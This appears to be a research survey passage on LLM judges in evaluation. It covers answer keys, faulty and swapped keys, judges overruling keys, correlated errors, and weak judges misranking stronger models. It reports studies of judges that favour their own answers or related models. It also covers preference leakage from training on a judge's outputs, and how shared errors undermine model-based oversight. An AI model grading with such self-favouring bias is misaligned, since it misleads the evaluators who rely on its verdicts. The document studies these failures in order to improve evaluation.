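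These errors can change which system ranks first. Without a key, both Qwen judges gave first place to the system that answered from memory without retrieval, although its true accuracy of 4.2% was the lowest of the six. Qwen3-14B marked 67.9% of that system's wrong answers correct, and Qwen3-8B marked 91.3% correct. Both judges belong to the same model family as the candidate, so self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers, may be part of the reason. Claude's ranking without a key was closer to the true ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be the same order).

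The kappa of 0.98 shows that Claude can match prose to a computed value almost without error, but not that the computed values are right. Han and colleagues checked the records and found 13 with suspiciously high efficiencies, many of them probably measured under indoor light. Six of the 755 answers depended on these records, and excluding them hardly changed the results.

### What a reference answer adds when tastes differ

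Solar-cell questions have definite answers, but many different responses can be good in tasks such as chat, instruction following and summarization. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested answer keys on such tasks in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and 11 weaker models judged which of two responses was better. A judge's accuracy was the share of pairs on which it chose the same response as people did.

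The judges averaged 79.1% with a prompt called RefEval, which explains in detail how to use the reference answer, and 73.7% with a similar prompt that had no reference. The explanation matters, because adding a reference with little guidance on how to use it raised an older prompt's score only from 72.3% to 74.0%.

Weaker judges tended to gain more, but some of the largest gains came from the better prompt. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with the older prompt to 77.5% with RefEval. It reached 72.3% with the new prompt and no reference, so the reference accounts for only about five of the 17 points. Llama 3.1 70B, already at 85.6%, gained 0.3 points, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost about one point.

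References also made the judges agree with each other more often, on 81.4% of choices instead of 76.6%. Judges that share a faulty key can agree on wrong verdicts, so higher agreement alone isn't evidence of better judging. In these experiments, the judges also matched human choices more often, so the references did more than lead them to make the same errors.

A correct reference can make judging worse when the task allows many good answers. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in news summaries. When a judge also had the original article, a larger share of the errors it reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of that improvement. With only the reference summary, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, close to chance (0.5) and slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither text. The judge may have treated harmless differences from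 the reference as mistakes. References did help on questions with a single answer.

### When the key is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the human-written keys, keeping the style the same but adding a false fact or a bad step that led to a different final answer. For comparison, they gave judges keys from other questions. The table shows kappa for the five judges together when they marked single responses to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

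| Key | All questions | Judge could answer | Judge couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| From another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The judge graded worse with a subtly wrong key than with no key or a key about something else. An irrelevant key is probably easier for a judge to recognize and set aside. Kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22 on questions the judge could have graded well by itself. On questions it couldn't answer, its verdicts were already about as poor without a key as with a wrong one.

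The wrong keys mostly caused false rejections. A judge that followed them strictly would fail almost every response, correct or incorrect, so its kappa would be about zero. The judges did slightly better because they sometimes passed correct responses anyway. Most of those passes came from poor reasoning, such as falsely stating that the response matched the key. In a few cases, the judge identified the key as wrong and graded the response by its own knowledge, which Krumdick and colleagues call "overruling".

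Keys can also be faulty by accident, as were 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench. Evaluators may not have to write every key by hand to avoid this, since the checked GPT-4o keys did nearly as well as the human ones, with overlapping margins of error. But this comparison includes only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. On harder questions, a checker would have to reject the model's wrong answers and supply correct ones.

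### When the judge believes something else

A subtly wrong key about lease accounting may not contradict anything the judge is sure of. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied keys that do contradict what the judge is sure of. They took about 3,450 questions from NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). For each question, they paired the correct key with a false one of the same type. GPT-4o wrote one sentence giving the correct answer and another giving the false one. Thirteen judges then graded each sentence against each key, and a verdict counted as accurate if it followed the key in the prompt.

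In a random swap, the false key was the answer to another question in the set. For example, the key for a question about Mowgli's main enemy became "Bing Russell". One judge, given "Bing Russell" as both the answer and the key, reasoned that the enemy should be Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 chose a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. The table shows accuracy (%) with random swaps for ten of the judges. The thinking versions of Qwen 3 produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

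| Judge | NQ-Open, original key | NQ-Open, swapped key | SciQ, original key | SciQ, swapped key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 | 71.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0 | 74.3 | 99.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 92.7 | 35.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 98.2 | 74.5 | 99.1 | 54.7 |
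| Qwen 3 4B, thinking | 98.1 | 83.5 | 98.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 |

In this test, a judge that failed every answer would be right half the time, and a judge that ignored the key and graded by the truth would score zero. GPT-4o was closer to the first. On NQ-Open with swapped keys, it correctly failed 91.7% of the answers that contradicted the key, but passed only 26.8% of those that matched it. It seems to have required an answer to match both the key and its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B tended more to use its own knowledge instead of the key. On SciQ, it passed about 77% of the true answers even though they contradicted the swapped key.

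Plausible swaps, which are closer to the mistakes in real keys, lowered accuracy less than random swaps did. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.0 points with plausible swaps, compared with 37.3 with random ones, and GPT-5's fell by 1.2 with plausible swaps. The random-swap drops are therefore a poor guide to how often judges disregard keys in ordinary benchmarks. However, even with the correct key in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B passed more than half of the plausible wrong answers on SciQ.

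Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' reliance on their own answers to the questions. To test this, they collected questions where a judge's answer differed from the original key, and made the judge's answer the new key. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. So the judges can compare an answer with a substituted key when that key matches their own answer.

On these questions, the original key contradicted the judge's own answer, yet the judge was about equally accurate with either key, so the test doesn't show that disagreement alone makes a judge disregard a key. Some of the disagreements were slight, such as one where the original key was "separationism" and GPT-4o had answered "secularism". The strength of the judge's belief seems to matter more. False keys that named famous people caused larger drops than those that named obscure people, and drops were smaller on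 questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about permanent ones.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the key, which reduced the random-swap drop on NQ-Open from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason first reduced the drop for plausible swaps but often increased it for random ones, from 48.7 points to 66.2 on SciQ. In 50 cases where reasoning turned an accurate verdict into an inaccurate one, the written reasoning always showed the judge using its own knowledge instead of the key.

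Lee and colleagues' results support the claim that adding parameters to otherwise similar models without built-in reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the weakness. On NQ-Open, the random-swap drop was 23.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 30.4 for the 32B version and 24.2 for the 72B version. They conclude more broadly that the weakness persists as models become more capable, but the drop was 37.3 points for GPT-4o, 27.2 for GPT-4.1 and only 2.8 for GPT-5. Qwen 3 30B lost 28.9 points in its ordinary version and 7.2 in its thinking version. Size may also help among thinking models, since the 4B version lost 40.0 points on SciQ and the 30B version lost 13.8.

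Something in how developers train reasoning models seems to make them much better at following a key, and asking GPT-4o to reason step by step doesn't produce the same improvement. The table can't show what it is, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, but it does show that capable judges don't always have this weakness. Evaluators who still use GPT-4o or an older open model have more reason to worry about it than those who use GPT-5 or a large reasoning model.

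### Should a judge overrule the key?

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the key as an error. This is right when the key defines the correct answer. For example, a question may concern an event that happened after the judge's training, a company's own policy, or an invented world where the usual facts don't hold. In these cases, the evaluator wants the judge to use the key, however odd it looks.

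When the key is supposed to record a fact but is wrong, however, a judge that passes a true answer corrects the benchmark, and GPT-5's adherence to the key becomes a disadvantage. On NQ-Open with plausible false keys, GPT-5 passed 99.6% of the false answers that matched the key and failed 97.0% of the true ones. GPT-4o did a little better by this standard, because it passed only 71.2% of the matching false answers. But it also failed 96.6% of the true answers, so a candidate model that gave true answers would score almost as low with GPT-4o as with GPT-5.

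How much overruling helps depends on how many keys are wrong. Let $w$ be the share of wrong keys, $a$ the chance that the judge overrules a wrong key, and $b$ the chance that it overrules a right one. Suppose that overruling a wrong key always corrects a verdict and overruling a right key always spoils one. Overruling then improves the verdicts overall only if

$$w\,a > (1-w)\,b$$

If 37.5% of the keys are wrong, as in the MT-Bench sample when all 15 faulty keys count as wrong, overruling does more good than harm once the judge is more than about 1.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong key as a right one. If 2% are wrong, the judge must be more than 49 times as likely. So on a carefully checked benchmark, even a judge that is good at spotting wrong keys will usually do more harm than good by overruling the key.

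Some evaluators write a rule into the prompt for answers that depart from the key. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, tells the judge to generally penalize departures "unless you are certain they are legally correct and relevant". *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, also treats the model solution as the standard, but tells the judge to give comparable points to a defensible alternative if it fits the facts of the case and the reasoning is sound. The *BenGER* rule suits a field in which lawyers can make good arguments for different conclusions. The *LEXam* rule depends on the judge's certainty, so a judge that is confidently wrong will apply it badly.

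When Shi and colleagues instructed judges only to pick whichever response was more similar to the reference, the judges reached 77.7% accuracy. With the RefEval prompt, which added instructions to consider the task's instructions and check the facts, they reached 79.1%. Letting the judge look beyond the reference seems to help slightly, at least on open-ended tasks.

Evidence from outside the model is a better reason than the judge's memory to depart from a key. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's keys but that their annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the keys gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a set of 624 answers, key-based judging wrongly passed five and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the keys left out acceptable answers. So when time for checking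 is short, the failed answers are the better place to look for faults in the keys.

An evaluator can also have the judge grade strictly by the key and report in a separate field whether the key appears wrong. A person then checks the reported keys, corrects the faulty ones and reruns the grading. This uses the judge's knowledge to find bad keys without letting it change a score unnoticed.

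## Treating a stronger model's verdict as the standard

Evaluators who lack good answer keys often use the strongest model they can afford as the standard. They score a candidate model by how often its answers match the stronger model's, or score a small judge by how often its verdicts match a larger judge's.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, built early judges of this kind on a large scale. They collected 105,000 tasks with answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score pairs of answers and explain the scores. They trained models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on about 100,000 of these judgments, which cost about $4,000, and kept 5,000 for testing. The largest model matched GPT-4's verdict on 89.0% of the test pairs.

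Zhu and colleagues compare their judge's agreement with GPT-4 to 82%, the highest agreement rate between people on MT-Bench, and describe the judge as surpassing human agreement. The comparison favors the judge because it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, while the people on MT-Bench had not trained on each other's. On a separate test set with human labels, the largest JudgeLM model matched the people on 75.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 matched them on 66.5%. Scoring JudgeLM against GPT-4's verdicts on that set would therefore have counted some decisions that matched the human labels as errors.

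For yes-or-no verdicts, a small judge's rate of agreement with a reference judge gives a range for the small judge's accuracy if the reference judge's accuracy is known. If the two agree on a share $a$ of answers and the reference judge is right on a share $r$, the small judge's accuracy lies between $a + r - 1$ and $1 - |a - r|$. With 90% agreement and a reference judge that is right 80% of the time, the range is 70% to 90%. The small judge's accuracy is 70% if it disagrees only where the reference judge is right, and 90% if it disagrees only where the reference judge is wrong. The same formulas give a range of 73.5% to 92.5% for the small judge that Chang and colleagues trained on GPT-5's verdicts.

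Agreement with a reference judge can stand in for accuracy if the judge is right more often than the models it grades, its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, and it stays the same for as long as evaluators compare the scores.

### When the candidate is better than the judge

A reference judge that is weaker than the candidates can rank them in reverse order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. An evaluator without the true answers scores each model by how often it agrees with the judge, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, even though B answered more questions correctly.

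| Model | True score | Right where the judge is wrong | Wrong where the judge is wrong | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

A loses ten points on the questions that it got right and the judge got wrong. It gains ten on the questions that both got wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. B shares fewer mistakes with the judge, so it scores lower. If the judge's accuracy is $j$ and a candidate with accuracy $t$ gets everything right that the judge does, the candidate's score is $1 + j - t$, so each point of accuracy it gains lowers its score by a point. A's score happens to equal its true accuracy, so an evaluator who checked only A would not notice the problem.

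The proof assumes that A and B correctly answer every question that the judge does. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which better classifiers were mostly right wherever worse ones were. If the candidates' mistakes were independent of the judge's, A would score 74 and B 77, which are both far too low but in the right order. A weak judge therefore reverses a ranking only if the candidates' mistakes also fall largely on questions that the judge gets wrong.

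Most free-text questions have many possible wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Let $m$ be the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A then scores $80 + 10m$ and B scores $80 + 5m$. If each model picks at random from three wrong options, $m$ is one third and the scores are 83.3 and 81.7. If they never give the same wrong answer, both score 80. A's lead shrinks as the wrong answers become more varied, but B never moves ahead, because the judge marks B wrong on all 15 questions that B answers correctly and the judge does not.

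Real rankings show a milder version of this. Dorner and colleagues took the ten models that led in July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and scored them against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate. The order changed a great deal, though it did not reverse completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the best model from each of several companies as the judge, on data from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones.

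High agreement with the true labels only partly protects against bias in a judge's scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose verdicts are right 95% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by five points. Without further information, an evaluator can trust the judge's ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than ten points, and the leading models on a benchmark usually differ by much less.

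### Errors that models share

The severity of the reversal depends on how often judges and candidates make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 HELM questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. At that rate, model A in the example would score 86 and model B 83. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models of similar size. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and size.

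Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this affects judges that read free-text answers. They selected 8,707 questions that make sense without their answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. Each candidate model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each candidate's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. Their similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its chance term is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. The judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

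Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 with the candidates' accuracy held constant. Goel and colleagues note that they can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's abilities. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if judges tend to overlook mistakes they would make themselves.

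Stronger judges still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set in which the better answer is known. The judges were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, both err on about 0.6% when their errors are independent and on almost 5% when the correlation is 0.56. In the second case, one judge repeats about 60% of the other's mistakes, so agreement between two frontier models is weak evidence that either is right.

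Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels. If 2% of the labels were wrong, all three judges would be marked wrong on those pairs whenever they chose correctly, which would account for about a quarter of each judge's measured errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten judges built from small open models. But those judges err on more than a third of pairs, so a few wrong labels affect their results much less.

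The frontier judges' errors were almost unrelated to those of the small open models, with a correlation of 0.07. Mixing the two groups adds independent evidence but doesn't always improve the verdicts. A majority of six frontier and five open judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%. A different kind of model may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language-model judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. Possible causes include shared training and unstated grading conventions.

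Errors that judges share can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench and had ten open judges vote on each pair. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

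### Judges that favour their own answers and their relatives

When the judge or a related model is also being tested, shared errors can look like favouritism, though real favouritism sometimes occurs too. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked the strength of a model's self-preference to how well it could recognize its own text. A judge might also prefer its own answer because that answer really is better, or because the judge can't tell which answer is better, and later researchers have tried to rule out both explanations.

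Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the strong judges' self-preference was justified. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But in the rarer cases where its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time on the mathematics questions and 73% of the time on MMLU.

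A judge that got a question wrong may also fail to recognize the right answer when another model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. The judge's uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results they reproduced lost statistical significance. The extra preference for the judge's own inferior answers was sometimes still sizable. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it was 4.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 9.2 for the 14B version and 11.9 for the 32B version.

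The two studies also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps once they controlled for uncertainty. A simpler precaution is to hide who wrote each answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answer and found that self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who wrote the responses. Labelling a response as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever wrote it.

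Judges can favour other models from their own family, so excluding the judge itself from the ranking doesn't solve the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from those families. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest, so checking whether each judge prefers its own family's answers misleadingly makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that both judges favoured their own family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available credit from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

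All four families had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points when the judge came from the same family. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.1 points, so an advantage of this size could reorder such a list. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the advantage. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the advantage by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

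A candidate can also be related to its judge through training. Developers often fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model to grade the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and had the large models judge these students. Their leakage score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If the two judges' win rates for Gemini's student are reversed, the score for the pair is 20%.

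With GPT-4o and Gemini, the actual scores were 23.6% and 27.9% for the two pairs of students. With GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero, so the effect depends on the models involved. The effect also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. Outsiders can rarely rule it out, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### Judges that change and judges that age

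A biased judge can still be useful for tracking progress if its bias stays constant, but evaluators replace judges and companies withdraw them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Replacing Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 32B raised the judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. On PandaLM, which covers more kinds of tasks, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9%.

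Yang and colleagues also tested each step between successive Qwen3 sizes and between four releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a reliable improvement, and only on two of the four datasets. The stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places. A newer judge isn't necessarily better, and even an equally accurate one may make different mistakes and so score the same candidate differently. To compare new scores with old ones, an evaluator can keep the old answers and have the new judge regrade them.

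TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its two original judges, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness, ran on OpenAI's Curie model, which evaluators can no longer use for this purpose. Developers who publish as 3244we on the model-sharing site Hugging Face rebuilt the judges on Llama 3 8B and report accuracies of about 93% and 94%. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, so evaluators can't lose access to the new judges in the same way. But at 93% accuracy, the new judges could differ from the originals on enough answers to move a model's score by several points.

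A judge can also become less accurate as the answers it grades change, even if the judge itself stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. On difficult mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer answers than on the older ones.

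This drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. A better test is to compare different judges on the same new answers. Judges trained on the newer models' answers beat judges trained on the older ones in every such comparison, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also did nearly as well on the old answers, so retraining did little harm there. Almost every judge did worse on questions that were not in its training data, by up to 10.2 points. A small judge's agreement with its teacher on familiar questions may therefore overstate how well it will do on a new benchmark.

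### When checking is easier than answering

A judge that scores answers by comparing them with its own can't give a candidate credit for knowing more than the judge does. But most judges read the candidate's answer before giving a verdict, and checking an answer may be easier than producing it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this difference in difficulty "verification asymmetry".

In the example with models A and B, even a modest ability to check answers would let the judge rank the two models correctly. Suppose the judge grades perfectly on the 80 questions it can answer. On the other 20, it passes a right answer with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. B's expected lead over A is then $5(p - f)$ points. A judge that compares answers with its own has $p = 0$ and $f = 1$, which puts B five points behind. A judge that passes 70% of the right answers and 30% of the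 wrong ones on those 20 questions would give A 90 points and B 92.

The order is therefore right whenever the judge does better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on questions it can't answer itself. When Krumdick and colleagues tested judges without an answer key, GPT-4o could do this, though poorly, and Phi 4 could not.

Checking an answer is easier than producing it mainly when the answer contains something to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much accuracy would improve if a second model filtered out answers it judged wrong. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic and smaller in tasks such as factual recall. A model that solves a Sudoku has to search for the numbers, while a judge only has to check each row, column and box. But if a question asks for an old name of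 Beijing, the answer "Jicheng" contains no evidence that it is correct, so the judge has to know the name or look it up.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family as correct.

Even in mathematics, a model may be little better at judging answers than at solving the problems itself. Chandak and colleagues found that on MATH and MMLU-Pro, models checked answers without an answer key about as accurately as they answered the questions, and that smaller models were worse at checking. Chen and colleagues found that models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across mathematics, factual questions and programming.

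The results of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended frontier mathematics, look more encouraging. Three models checked the steps of their own solutions, and each consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had solved correctly. But that baseline is easy to beat, because a judge that marked every step correct would already match it.

Dorner and colleagues make an exception for tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform. On these tasks, a judge could more than halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate even a frontier model. Writing code that can be checked with good tests may be such a task, but answering a difficult factual question usually isn't.

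### Grading a model that surpasses the experts

A candidate may eventually be better than both the judge and the available experts, so that nobody can write a reliable answer key. Computation can still provide a standard when an answer has a precise specification. Evaluators can run a program on test cases, substitute a solution into the original equations, or run a formal proof through a proof checker. These checks don't require anyone to be more capable than the candidate, but they cover only what someone has specified, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

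Goel and colleagues suggest checking AI judges for consistency, and evaluators can do the same with the models being judged. If a model gives two different dates for the same event when the question is reworded, at least one is wrong, and evaluators can tell this without knowing the right date. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum number of errors, but consistent answers may also be wrong, since a model may make the same mistake every time. For predictions, evaluators can get independent evidence by waiting for the outcome or running an experiment, but this may take too long to guide development.

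Debating an answer with another model could also help a weaker judge. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate LLMBar questions for up to three rounds. When Qwen3 1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdict was 31.7 points more accurate than the first-round verdict. The researchers don't attribute this gain to the debate, because their program counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for the first answer and they had not stored the raw replies. GLM-5.1 was also right on 90% of these questions by itself, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help when neither judge would be right by itself.

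A model trained on an imperfect standard can become more accurate than that standard. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had been fine-tuned for each task. Averaged over 15 tasks, the small models were 79.2% accurate, and training on their labels raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. Goel and colleagues could measure this improvement only because the tasks had true labels. Scored against the small models' labels, the larger models would have lost points wherever they correctly answered a question that the small models got wrong.

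## What a verdict of "correct" measures

A verdict of "correct" can mean three things: that the answer matches the key, that the answer is true, or that everything in the response is true. One question in EVOUNA, the dataset whose answers Feng and colleagues fact-checked, asks for the largest city in Ohio. The key still names Cleveland, although Columbus is now larger, so the answer "Columbus" is true but doesn't match the key.

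| Response | Matches the key | Answer is true | Everything in it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cleveland" | Yes | No | No |
| "Columbus" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Columbus, on the shore of Lake Erie" | No | Yes | No |

If the evaluator changes the key to "Columbus", the first two columns agree for every response. The third response then passes both tests, even though Columbus is far from the lake.

Some prompts combine two of these claims in one verdict. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses a judge for mathematics answers that a program can't compare with the key. The prompt asks whether the answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". When the key is wrong, no answer can meet both conditions.

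### Hard cases in short answers

An answer can be right but more or less detailed than the key. Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows extra detail but not missing detail, so "Labrador" passes when the key is "dog", but not the reverse. This works if the key is as detailed as the question requires. But another EVOUNA question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and the key is "Moonee Ponds", a suburb of Melbourne. "Melbourne" would fail under this rule, although Feng and colleagues' annotators accepted it.

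Judges have also often accepted answers that lack detail. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones. Llama 3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. Both judges are now old, and some of the answers they missed may have been reasonable to accept. The paper's example of an underspecified answer lists the Tudor monarchs as Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary and Elizabeth. Only one Tudor monarch had each of the last three names, so the list still identifies all five.

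Chandak and colleagues accept a numerical answer if its relative error, the difference between the answer and the key divided by their average, is below 1%. The rule suits most physical quantities, but read literally, it also accepts 2009 when the key is 1990, because 19 years is 0.95% of the average. It can also give different results in different units. An answer of 300 K differs from a key of 298.15 K by about 0.6%, but the same temperatures in Celsius, 26.85 and 25, differ by 7%. If the key is zero, every nonzero answer fails, however small. Evaluators can avoid these problems by setting a tolerance for each question, in the units of its key, and requiring exact matches for years and counts.

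The key has to list every correct answer to a question, and each answer has to include everything the question asks for. Feng and colleagues found a question that asked for both the source and the end of a river, but its key gave only the end.

Keys also go out of date, as the Ohio key did. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, selected the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks, searched the web for current answers, and compared these with the keys. They classed between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of these keys as outdated. They also tested eight models, which lost credit for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

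These figures are probably too high. BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, and almost two thirds of them are unlikely to have flipped in six years. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, about 10% did not reflect the evidence found. GPT-4o mini, which lost the most credit on four of the five benchmarks, had also extracted answers from the search results, so its answers may sometimes have matched its own extraction errors. On Natural Questions, it supposedly lost credit on 24.1% of the questions when only 24.2% had outdated keys, so it would have had to give the current answer to nearly all of them. Still, outdated keys penalize a model only for giving the current answer, so they do most harm to the models with the most up-to-date knowledge.

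### The same answer under different rules

The Dame Edna question shows how much a verdict depends on the written rule. The table applies four rules to three answers. The first rule, from *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), accepts an answer that contains the key and isn't much longer than it. The second is Chandak and colleagues' prompt. The third, from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues' *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), requires a specific answer and counts giving two different answers as wrong. The fourth is a scoring form by Feng and colleagues, described below.

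| Answer | Contains the key | Chandak and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | Fail | Fail | Fail | About 1 |
| "Moonee Ponds or Geelong" | Pass | Unclear | Fail | About 0.25 |
| "Moonee Ponds, near Sydney" | Pass | Pass | Unclear | About 0.25 |

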